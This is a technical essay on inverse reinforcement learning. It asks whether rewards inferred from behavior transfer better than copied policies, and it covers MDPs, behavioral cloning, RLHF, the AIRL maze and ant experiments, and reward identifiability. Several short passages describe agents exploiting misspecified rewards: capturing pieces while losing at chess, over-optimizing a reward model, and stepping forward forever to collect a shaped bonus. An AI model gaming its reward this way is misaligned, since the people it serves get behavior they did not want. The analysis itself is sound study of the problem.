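# Do reward functions still transfer better than policies, now that large pretrained policies generalize?

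## Rewards, policies and how each is learned from people

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behavior. A reward function scores states, actions or whole responses, and the agent tries to maximize its total score. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the IRL problem in 2000, thought the reward was the better thing to learn from a person because it would still apply where a copied policy failed. Engineers have since built large networks that mostly copy behavior, including language models and newer robot controllers, and these handle many situations that nobody prepared them for. Whether Ng and Russell's claim still holds depends on what a reward and a policy each contain,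 and on how each is learned from human behavior.

### The decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law (the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another), a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still matters.

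*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the example of a battery-powered robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or return to its base and recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can. If the battery dies during a search, the robot gets a reward of −3, someone has to rescue it, and it starts again fully charged. Sutton and Barto leave the probabilities and can counts as symbols; the table replaces them with illustrative numbers.

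| Battery | Action | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | stays high (probability 0.7) or drops to low (0.3) | 2 |
| high | wait | stays high | 1 |
| low | search | stays low (0.5) | 2 |
| low | search | dies, rescue, back to high (0.5) | −3 |
| low | wait | stays low | 1 |
| low | recharge | back to high | 0 |

The robot should maximize its return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

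G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the process ends at the next step.

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following that policy. For a can-collecting robot with γ = 0.9, the value of starting fully charged is about 11.8 if the robot always searches, whatever its battery level, and about 15.7 if it searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one. The second policy is optimal because no other policy does better.

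Given the reward and the transition law, a computer can find that policy by planning. One standard method, value iteration, starts by setting the value of every state to zero and then repeats the update

V(s) ← maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In the example, the first two rounds favor waiting on a low battery, since recharging earns nothing by itself. By the third round the value of a charged battery has grown enough for recharging to win, and it keeps winning from then on. Murphy shows that every round shrinks the largest remaining error at least by the factor γ. Where nobody knows the transition law, the agent has to learn from trial and error instead, and the term reinforcement learning usually refers to that case.

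The instruction to recharge comes from the calculation, not from the reward, and it depends on the battery as much as on the cans. Sutton and Barto recommend writing rewards this way, to specify what one wants but not how to get it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces but lose the game.

### Two ways to learn from demonstrations

For many tasks, nobody can write the reward down. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL by Jordan Alexander (2018), gives the example of driving, where a designer would have to list everything that matters on the road and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. But people can drive, and the designer can record them doing it.

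The direct use of such recordings is imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated behavior. In its plainest form, behavioral cloning, this is ordinary supervised learning. The data are pairs of a state s and the action a that the demonstrator took there, and training looks for the policy π that maximizes the average of

log π(a | s)

over those pairs. Suppose a person operates the can robot, meets a low battery a hundred times, recharges on ninety of those occasions and waits on the other ten. The cloned policy will recharge with probability 0.9. The calculation makes no use of the transition law, and it contains no guess about why the operator recharged.

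Cloning trains a policy only on states the expert reached, so one mistake can take the policy to a state the demonstrations don't cover. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length, a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) restates. The growth is only linear if the learner can try out its own policy and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches.

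IRL uses the same recordings differently. It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated actions are optimal, or nearly so. Ng and Russell's paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, begins by characterizing every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. For a finite set of states, with rewards that depend only on the state, the condition is short. Call the action that the expert takes in each state a₁ and any alternative a. Write P for the table of transition probabilities under an action and R for the list of rewards. Then the expert is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

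(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The factor (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, is the list of state values under the expert's policy. So the condition requires that the expert's action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The transition law appears twice in the condition, so inferring a reward from behavior requires knowing or assuming how the world responds to actions.

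Many different rewards can satisfy the condition. Alexander points out that a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it for any behavior. Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell therefore prefer those that are small, mostly zero, and make the expert's action beat the next best by a wide margin. These preferences exclude silly answers, but they do not supply information that the behavior lacks. In the can example, searching on a low battery becomes the best choice only if the penalty for a rescue is less than about 0.6 of a can. Penalties of 1, 3 and 30 all produce the same optimal behavior, so someone watching a robot that always recharges in time cannot tell which of them its owner had in mind.

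When the demonstrations are recorded runs rather than a complete policy, IRL works in a loop. The algorithm picks a reward, finds a policy that does well under it, compares the result with the expert's runs, adjusts the reward and repeats. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) made this manageable by assuming that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the algorithm only has to find the weights. The result is still a reward, so someone has to run planning or reinforcement learning on it to get a policy.

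In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give cloning and IRL the same objective, which is to maximize the log-probability of what the expert did. Cloning searches over the policies that the network can represent, while IRL searches over reward functions and scores each by how probable the demonstrations are under its optimal policy. IRL therefore nests one optimization inside another, because scoring a reward function requires finding its optimal policy.

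### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. That makes it a policy in the sense above. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. In Sun and van der Schaar's example, the state is "The color of the sky". The model picks "is", and the state becomes "The color of the sky is". The model then picks "blue", and continues until it picks a special token that ends the response.

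The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, with one term log π(next token | text so far) for each token. Pretraining maximizes this sum over a huge collection of documents, which for Meta's Llama 3 contained more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues. This is the behavioral cloning objective from the last section, with the documents' writers as the demonstrators. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual next stage, maximizes the same quantity on a much smaller set of prompts with good answers written by human experts or a stronger model. Both stages are imitation, and neither uses a reward.

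Text generation comes with every part of a decision process except the reward. Sun and van der Schaar class it as an MDP without a reward function, where the reward has to come from data. When complete responses are scored, the usual convention, which *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out, is to assign the whole score to the final token, give zero to every earlier one, and not discount. Without discounting, a correct answer gets the same credit whether it is 300 tokens long or 300,000.

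The transition law is also unusual, because appending a token is deterministic, fully known and the same for every prompt. "A changed environment" therefore does not mean quite the same thing for a language model as for a robot with a new battery. Within a single response, only the prompts and the standard for judging the answer can change. Transitions become uncertain, as they are for a robot, once the text includes replies from outside. Murphy gives the example of a chatbot, whose conversations depend on what its users write.

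### Robot policies that take instructions

The robotic counterpart is the vision-language-action model (VLA). The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) counts a system as a VLA only if it takes both camera images and natural-language instructions as input and grounds them in action. A model that merely picks from a menu of ready-made skills does not qualify. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as

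π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ)

where I stands for the images, ℓ for the instruction and q for the robot's sense of its own position. The output A is usually a chunk of several future actions, not a single one. Committing to a chunk at a time reduces the compounding of errors that troubles cloned policies. Most VLAs see only the present moment and have no record of what they did a minute ago, so for any task where the past matters, their input falls short of a full Markov state.

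Builders of a VLA take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. RT-2, the first model called a VLA, wrote robot actions as text tokens, so the part of the network that chose the next word could also choose the next movement without modification. The robot data are mostly recordings of people steering robots by remote control. RT-1, a forerunner of RT-2, learned from about 130,000 such episodes, and the later model π₀ from roughly 10,000 hours. To adapt a VLA to a particular robot or task, builders usually do more supervised training on demonstrations, although Kadam and Parsa report that reinforcement learning on a robot's own attempts has recently become practical at scale.

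Language models and VLAs can both be called "pretrained policies", meaning large networks trained mainly by imitation on broad data and then used for many tasks. They differ most in their transition laws. A VLA's transition law is the physics of an arm, a room and the objects in it, which nobody can write down exactly and which differs from one kitchen to the next.

### Preference fine-tuning

Developers usually continue training a model after imitation. Preference fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained model using comparisons of its outputs, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

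Developers first collect comparisons, in which a labeler, either a person or another AI model, sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The labeler prefers a response that suggests a polite apology with an explanation over one that suggests saying the student was busy and professors have to deal with it. Choosing between responses is much easier than writing a good one, which Sun and van der Schaar give as a main reason why developers collect comparisons at scale.

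The next step turns the comparisons into a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. As Nathan Lambert explains it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

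P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other is preferred 73 percent of the time, and one that scores two points higher is preferred 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning, and adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing.

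The formula assumes that all the choices come from one ranking plus noise, but a group's choices may not fit any single ranking. Zeng and colleagues construct an example with three people, each of whom ranks three answers consistently. As a group, they prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two votes to one, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

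In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model r, with a penalty for drifting from the model it started as, the reference model π_ref. The quantity to maximize is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy has a simple form. It multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales, so that the probabilities again add up to one. (Read backwards, the same relation assigns a reward to any fine-tuned model.) If the reference model was equally likely to give either of two responses and one of them scores a point higher, then β = 1 moves the odds to 73 against 27, while β = 0.1 all but eliminates the weaker response. The penalty is there because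 the reward model is an estimate, and optimizing too hard against an estimate eventually makes the real quality fall.

Sun and van der Schaar count this whole procedure as IRL, since it infers a reward from human data and then optimizes it. The kind of evidence differs from Ng and Russell's, because a labeler can judge a backflip without being able to do one, but the mathematics is nearly the same. Zeng and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice of one response over every other possible response, and a comparison as a choice over a single alternative. Their IRL objective reduces to the Bradley-Terry objective when there are only two possible responses and the reference model gives them equal probability.

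## The argument that a reward transfers better than a policy

### Origin and wording

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Arora and Doshi credit him with the point that a reward function is inherently more transferable than the observed agent's policy. Adding noise to the transition law, for example, does not affect the reward. But they explain that even a slight change like this probably makes the learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it.

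Two years later, Ng and Russell gave the claim its best-known form. The Gradient quotes them as calling the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They did not present this as a finding. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* lists theory, algorithms and trials on simple problems, but no comparison of a reward with a policy after the environment changes.

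Ng used the sentence again in a 2004 paper with Abbeel. They write that the whole field of reinforcement learning "is founded on the presupposition" that the reward, rather than the policy or the value function, is the best definition of the task, and conclude from this only that learning the reward "seems natural". The claim therefore rests on the field's habit of specifying a task by writing a reward and letting a computer find the policy. Given that habit, a reward looked like the right thing to infer when nobody could write one.

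Later authors have repeated the claim with varying confidence. *IRLAS* (2018), a paper on the automatic design of neural networks, cites it as "a common presupposition" and concludes from it that IRL is a more effective form of imitation than copying a policy. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) still list it under the word "Presupposition". The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the reward more cautiously, as "potentially more informative" than a policy in certain cases.

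### Succinct, robust, transferable

These are separate properties, and a reward could have one without the others.

A reward can take far fewer numbers to write down than a policy. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square blocks. The reward had one weight per block, and each weight had a 90 percent chance of being zero, so six or seven numbers were usually enough to describe what the expert wanted. A policy for the same grid has to specify an action for each of the 16,384 cells. Outside simulation, Arora and Doshi report that IRL described an expert helicopter pilot's preferences with weights on 24 features.

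The short description depends on having the right features, though. Abbeel and Ng remark that the true reward for driving might be "personal happiness", a brief description that a computer can't use until someone writes happiness as a function of the car's situation. In the grid, they gave the algorithm the blocks in advance. Policies can be short too. For example, "keep one hand on the left wall" gets a walker out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer one.

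When IRL is compared with cloning, robustness usually means that a policy can cope with its own mistakes in an unchanged environment. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports that policies learned through IRL are often more robust than cloned ones, because they avoid cloning's trouble with states the expert never visited. But this protection comes from acting in the environment during training, which exposes the IRL learner to the consequences of its errors. A learner that copies the expert gets similar protection without a reward if it also practices in the environment and consults the expert.

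Transferability matters most here. It means that a reward inferred in one environment or from one agent is still the right one to maximize in another environment or for another agent.

### Five premises

The reward-transfer argument says that one should infer a reward from behavior, not copy the policy, because the reward still applies when the environment changes. It needs five premises:

1. A compact reward explains the behavior.
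2. That reward stays the same when the environment changes.
3. An observer can recover the reward from the behavior.
4. A planner or learner can compute a good policy from it in the new environment.
5. A copied policy does not adapt to the new environment.

According to the first four, inferring a reward works. Only the last includes the claim that copying fails, and without that claim IRL is an indirect way to get what supervised learning already provides.

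The first premise is related to, but weaker than, the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this hypothesis among the field's dogmas. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that the hypothesis fails if the reward can depend only on the current state and action, because some tasks have no such reward in some environments. For example, suppose a town accepts drivers who always keep left and drivers who always keep right, but not drivers who switch from street to street. If a reward makes both accepted policies optimal, then left and right are equally good on every street, so a driver who switches is optimal too. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* shows that the hypothesis also fails for whole families of natural tasks, including those with several objectives and those where the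 agent should avoid risk.

These proofs narrow the argument but don't refute it, because the argument requires a compact reward for the behavior in question, not for every possible task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also gives an efficient algorithm that determines whether a given task in a given environment has such a reward.

### The missing bridge

A small example shows what each of the other premises contributes. A walker wants to reach a place on the other side of a river. Each step gives a reward of −1 and arriving adds 10, with no discounting. The route over the bridge takes 3 steps, and a detour takes 7 steps. The expert takes the bridge and gets a total reward of 10 − 3 = 7.

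Then a flood carries the bridge away. An agent following a policy cloned from the expert's walks goes to the riverbank and tries to step forward. The state doesn't change, so the agent tries the same step again. After 20 steps it has lost 20. Re-optimization, which means computing a new policy from the same reward for the changed environment, finds the detour and earns 10 − 7 = 3. In this case, which is the one Russell had in mind, the reward transfers much better than the policy.

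The reward transfers better here because the example supplies the true one. Suppose instead that an observer has to infer it, and that the walker could also have stayed at home for a total of 0. The expert's crossings then show only that arriving is worth more than 3, so an inferred value of 5 fits every recorded walk as well as the true value of 10 does. After the flood removes the bridge, an algorithm that settled on 5 values the detour at 5 − 7 = −2 and keeps the walker at home, for a true total of 0 when the detour would have earned 3. The third premise has failed, and the new policy is better than the clone but worse than the one the true reward would give.

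An inferred reward can also include things that were only useful in the old environment. The expert always passed the near end of the bridge, so an algorithm might attach a bonus to it, say 1.5 for each step that ends there. While the bridge stands, the best plan is still to cross, because walking back and forth to collect the bonus again takes 2 steps, at −1 each, and gains only 1.5. Once the bridge is gone, stepping forward at the gap leaves the walker where it is, so each attempt earns 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The best plan under this reward is then to keep stepping forward forever, which is what the clone does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the general error. Rewards, whether people write them or algorithms learn them, often mix what someone wants for its own sake with what they think will help them get it. In that paper's example, even a slight mixture leads to very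 poor performance.

The fourth premise holds only if the planner has an up-to-date transition law, or enough trials to learn one. A planner with the true reward but last year's map will also send the walker to the gap. Trials can be expensive, and re-optimizing requires new ones in each new environment, in addition to those used to infer the reward.

The copied policy could instead take as input whether the bridge is standing, and be trained on the expert's walks from before and after the flood. This would still be behavioral cloning, with the same objective and no reward. The policy would learn to cross when the bridge is standing and take the detour when it isn't, and it would earn 3 after the flood, the same as re-optimization.

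| Method | True total, bridge standing | True total, bridge gone |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy that cannot see the bridge | 7 | −20 after 20 steps |
| Re-optimization, true reward | 7 | 3 |
| Re-optimization, arrival valued at 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Re-optimization, bonus at the near end of the bridge | 7 | −20 after 20 steps |
| Copied policy that sees the bridge, trained on both cases | 7 | 3 |

The copied policy in the last row reproduces the detour the expert worked out, without doing any planning itself. If the detour floods too and a ferry starts running, a planner needs only a corrected map, while the copied policy needs either recordings of people taking ferries or some way of generalizing from other cases. So the fifth premise doesn't hold for every policy. It holds for policies whose input doesn't show the change, or whose training didn't prepare them to respond to it.

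Pretrained policies mainly challenge this premise. Their inputs are rich enough to show most changes, and their training data include many bridges, detours and ferries. Their success means that the comparison between rewards and policies depends on how much variation the training data cover and how far a network generalizes beyond them, which only experiments can settle. It is not evidence that behavior lacks a compact reward or that nobody could recover one.

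### What kind of change

"The environment changes" covers several different events, and the reward does not have the same advantage in all of them.

A flood changes the transition law, and so does the extra noise in Arora and Doshi's account. The argument for transferring a reward rather than a policy is strongest in this case, because people still want to go to the same place but the way to get there has changed.

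Formally, a change of body is also a change in the transition law, because the same motor command now has a different effect. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) still treats it separately from a change in the surroundings, because an injury also restricts what the agent can do. If the new body has entirely different motors, the old policy cannot run on it. A reward for being in the right place still applies, but a reward for particular motor commands does not.

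The new environment may also contain states that the old one lacked. Arora and Doshi expect that one would only have to extend the reward to these states, but might have to discard the policy. A reward defined as distance from the goal already has a value in any new street, while a table of rewards would need a new entry for it.

Sometimes only the observations change, as when fog covers the river or someone moves a robot's camera. Actions still have the same effects, and the best route is the same. If a network computes the reward from camera images, the reward has no built-in advantage over the policy, because both receive the same unfamiliar images. When a robot policy works in a kitchen with different wallpaper, that shows it can handle new observations, but not necessarily new physics.

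If the goal changes, the old reward is exactly the wrong thing to keep. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) studies this opposite problem, with sets of tasks that differ only in their reward. Abbeel and Ng's notation shows how the two problems relate. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy π is

value of π = w · μ(π)

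where w is the list of weights and μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent follows π. The weights describe what the agent wants. The feature totals depend on how the world responds. When the transition law changes, one keeps w and has to work out μ again, and when the goal changes, one keeps μ and replaces w.

The same formula shows why Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, one of the best-known early IRL methods, can guarantee expert-level performance without finding the true reward. The algorithm searches for a policy whose feature totals match the expert's. If they match closely, the two policies have nearly equal value whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng say the algorithm may never recover the true reward. But the guarantee covers feature totals only under the transition law used in training, so it doesn't extend to what happens after a flood.

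In plain text generation, every action appends a token, so the transition law never changes and Russell's case, the same goal under a new transition law, cannot arise. Different prompts give the model new starting states, and different users give it different goals. A reward model that misjudges an unusual prompt has failed to generalize to new states, and the bridge example has little bearing on that kind of failure.

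This case can arise when a model acts through tools. If it runs a command or queries a database, the result is added to the text and depends on software that other people update, so the same command may work on Monday and fail on Tuesday. A policy that kept repeating the command would be stuck. Usually, though, the failed command returns an error message, so the model can see that something has changed, like the walker who can see that the bridge is gone.

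### The maze and the disabled ant

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) is the classic test of the argument. Its method, AIRL, trains two networks against each other, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert rather than the policy, and the policy earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), works in much the same way but leaves no reward to reuse, because once the policy copies the expert perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every step.

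AIRL builds a reward into the discriminator by giving it the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward to transfer to a new environment. The terms with h absorb potential shaping, a change to the reward that telescopes along every path. Such a change does not affect the optimal policy under the training transition law but can alter it under another. In this version g depends only on the state, so it cannot simply encode which action the expert took.

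Fu and colleagues trained an expert on a known reward, hid that reward from the learners, and gave them the expert's demonstrations. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going around the left side of a wall in training and the right side in the test. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forward, and for the test the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. Arnob, who reused both tasks, says the disabled joints were about 150 times harder to move than the others.

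The methods that learned a reward then used it to train a new policy in the altered environment. The GAIL policy ran there without retraining. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, copied policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
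| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The disabled ant reached only about 40 percent of the score it reached with the true reward, but it learned to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the intact ant had run sideways. The copied policy, which had been nearly optimal on the intact ant, did not move the disabled one forward at all.

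In the maze, a reward that could depend on the action did no better than the copied policy (second row of the table), because it rewarded the old path, which was now blocked. Inferring a reward was therefore not enough for transfer; the reward also had to depend only on the state. This restriction lowered performance in the original environments. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored about 1,840 with the action-dependent reward and 892 with the state-only one. Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between GAIL and AIRL with an action-dependent reward when nothing changed between training and test.

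As a test of the whole argument, the experiment favored rewards. The expert had maximized a reward, and the experimenters scored both environments with that same reward, so the first two premises were guaranteed to hold. Re-optimization also included training in the altered maze and with the injured body, while the copied policy got no training in either.

The copied policy was trained with one wall position and one healthy body, so it could not have learned to respond to a different wall or a missing leg. Arnob wrote in 2020 that imitation algorithms "miserably fail" when the dynamics change, and the table supports this for policies trained this way. A fairer comparison would have included a policy that could observe the wall and the legs and was trained on many mazes and many bodies, but Fu and colleagues did not test one.

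## When a reward inferred from behavior carries over to new conditions

In the maze and ant experiments, a learned reward worked in the altered environment only if it depended on the state alone. The explanation lies in the third premise of the reward-transfer argument, that an observer can recover the reward from the behavior. Many rewards can explain the same behavior, and the extent to which the data determine the reward is called its identifiability. Theorists have worked this out fairly completely for small environments with known transition laws. Even perfect knowledge of one expert's policy does not fully determine the reward, and a wrong guess about the undetermined part may do no harm until the environment changes.

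### What behavior leaves open

Most of this theory assumes an expert who is slightly random. Such an expert maximizes the discounted sum of

r(s, a) + λ · H(π(· | s))

where the entropy H measures how evenly the expert spreads its choices over the actions, and λ sets how much that counts. The optimal policy then takes every action some of the time. If one action is worth λ more than another in the long run, the expert takes it about 2.7 times as often.

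A slightly random operator of the can-collecting robot sometimes searches on a low battery, but does so less often when the penalty for needing a rescue is larger. An observer can therefore learn about the size of the penalty from how often this happens, which would not be possible with a flawless operator.

They still don't determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits an expert of this kind. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward makes the expert's policy π optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

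r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The policy determines the first term, but the behavior doesn't restrict v. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, for example, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy determines only 80 of them, because each state has four independent action probabilities. The remaining 20 are the values of v, one for each state. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is just the log-probability of the action, as if the expert cared only about the present step. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods implicitly treat the expert as shortsighted in this way.

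The terms with v are an instance of potential shaping, which changes a reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the extra terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because everything after the first potential cancels. What remains depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so the optimal policy stays the same.

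The walker at the river, who loses 1 per step and earns 10 on arrival, shows how this can go wrong. If the near end of the bridge is given a potential of −5 and every other place a potential of 0, the three steps of the crossing earn −6, 4 and 9 instead of −1, −1 and 9. The total is still 7, and every other route to the goal keeps its total too. Someone who watches the walker cross therefore has no grounds for choosing between the two rewards.

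Then the flood carries the bridge away. If the observer stored the reward as a table of states and actions, the entry for stepping forward at the near end is still 4, although the step no longer leads anywhere. The best plan under this table is to walk to the gap and step forward forever, collecting 4 each time. Fu and colleagues make the general point that a shaped reward written in terms of states and actions depends on the old transition law, because it includes the potential of the state each action used to lead to.

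### Why one environment gives no guarantee

Listing where each step ends in the table as well would have avoided this failure. The walker at the gap ends where it began, so the two potentials cancel and the step correctly earns −1. But a reward that depends on the next state is ambiguous in another way. The expert's policy reflects only the average reward of each action, so the observer cannot tell what reward each possible outcome earns.

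*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other three directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any move that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the opposite amounts on the left. (The numbers are illustrative.) Trying to go right gives an average reward of 1 under both functions, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and trying to go up gives an average of 0 under both, so the expert behaves the same way under either. If the floor then dries and every move goes exactly where the agent intends, the agent goes right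 under the first function and left under the second.

Skalse and Abate prove that for any change to the transition law, even in a single state, some reward that fits the expert's behavior perfectly has different optimal policies from the true reward under the new law. They also measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how differently two rewards rank policies, and find that the gap between rewards that fit can reach 1. The theorems cover perfectly optimal experts and the two most common models of slightly random ones.

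The same holds for the discount factor, and here the cause is potential shaping, even when the reward depends on the next state. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or through B, and we add 90 to the reward for the step from A to B and subtract 100 from the reward for the step from B to C. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, because 90 − 0.9 · 100 = 0. With 0.95, they add up to −5, which may be enough to turn the agent away from B, and larger numbers would reverse any preference. Skalse and Abate show that the only exceptions are environments where the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

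These are worst cases. An algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards may well avoid the bad ones, but the demonstrations provide no evidence against them.

### What counts as a transferable reward

Fu and colleagues define the ideal. A learned reward is disentangled, with respect to a true reward and a set of transition laws, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every law in the set. Learning from a finite number of demonstrations can't achieve this exactly, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow a margin. A learned reward r̂ is ε-transferable to a set of laws if, for every law P in the set,

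(best achievable value under P) − (value under P of the policy that is optimal for r̂) ≤ ε

with both values computed from the true reward, including the entropy bonus. An engineer who re-optimizes r̂ in any of these environments then loses at most ε.

The same two researchers had earlier proved how much an observer must know for ε to be zero. If the set of laws contains even a small neighborhood of a single law, the observer has to know the reward up to an added constant. The constant doesn't matter because adding 5 to the reward at every step changes no decision. In the example, the number of unknowns would have to fall from 20 to one.

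### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to infer a reward that carries over to new conditions is to consider only rewards that depend on the state alone. A state-only reward for 20 states has 20 unknown numbers, and the policy provides 80 from which to infer them. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is state-only, a state-only reward learned in one environment is disentangled for all transition laws, provided the environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect. They also prove that a reward must be state-only to be disentangled for every law. This restriction excludes some plausible true rewards, such as that of someone who dislikes effort, which depends on actions.

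The condition on the environment has caused trouble. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a simpler one. They take the table P of transition probabilities averaged over the expert's actions and require that

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. Using the theory of large random matrices, they argue that big environments satisfy this with high probability, and they blame poor transfer in practice on the reinforcement learning algorithms instead.

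But their condition isn't sufficient. If there are two states, and the next state is the first one with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, then P − I has rank 1, as required. Yet the expert has no reason to prefer any action, so it behaves the same way under every state-only reward. Averaging over actions hides whether they have different effects. Cao and colleagues derived a condition that does test for this. It subtracts each action's transition table from the first action's, stacks the differences, and requires the result to have rank |S| − 1.

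### Watching the expert in two environments

The other way is to collect more behavior. Suppose an expert with one fixed reward acts under two transition laws, P₁ and P₂. The formula of Cao and colleagues then gives two expressions for the reward, one from each policy. Setting them equal gives one equation for each state and action, where the unknowns are the expert's state values in the two environments, v₁ and v₂. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 equations for 40 unknowns.

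Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. Write the block [I − γ₁P₁ₐ, I − γ₂P₂ₐ] for each action a and stack the blocks. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

rank of the stacked blocks = 2|S| − 1

The rank can't reach 2|S| because the added constant always leaves one degree of freedom. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes what happens when the rank condition fails. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong reward, both policies are also consistent with the wrong reward, and no amount of data from these two environments can rule it out.

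Rolland and colleagues show that observing a patient and an impatient expert in the same environment, with the same transition law, can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the actions have sufficiently different effects.

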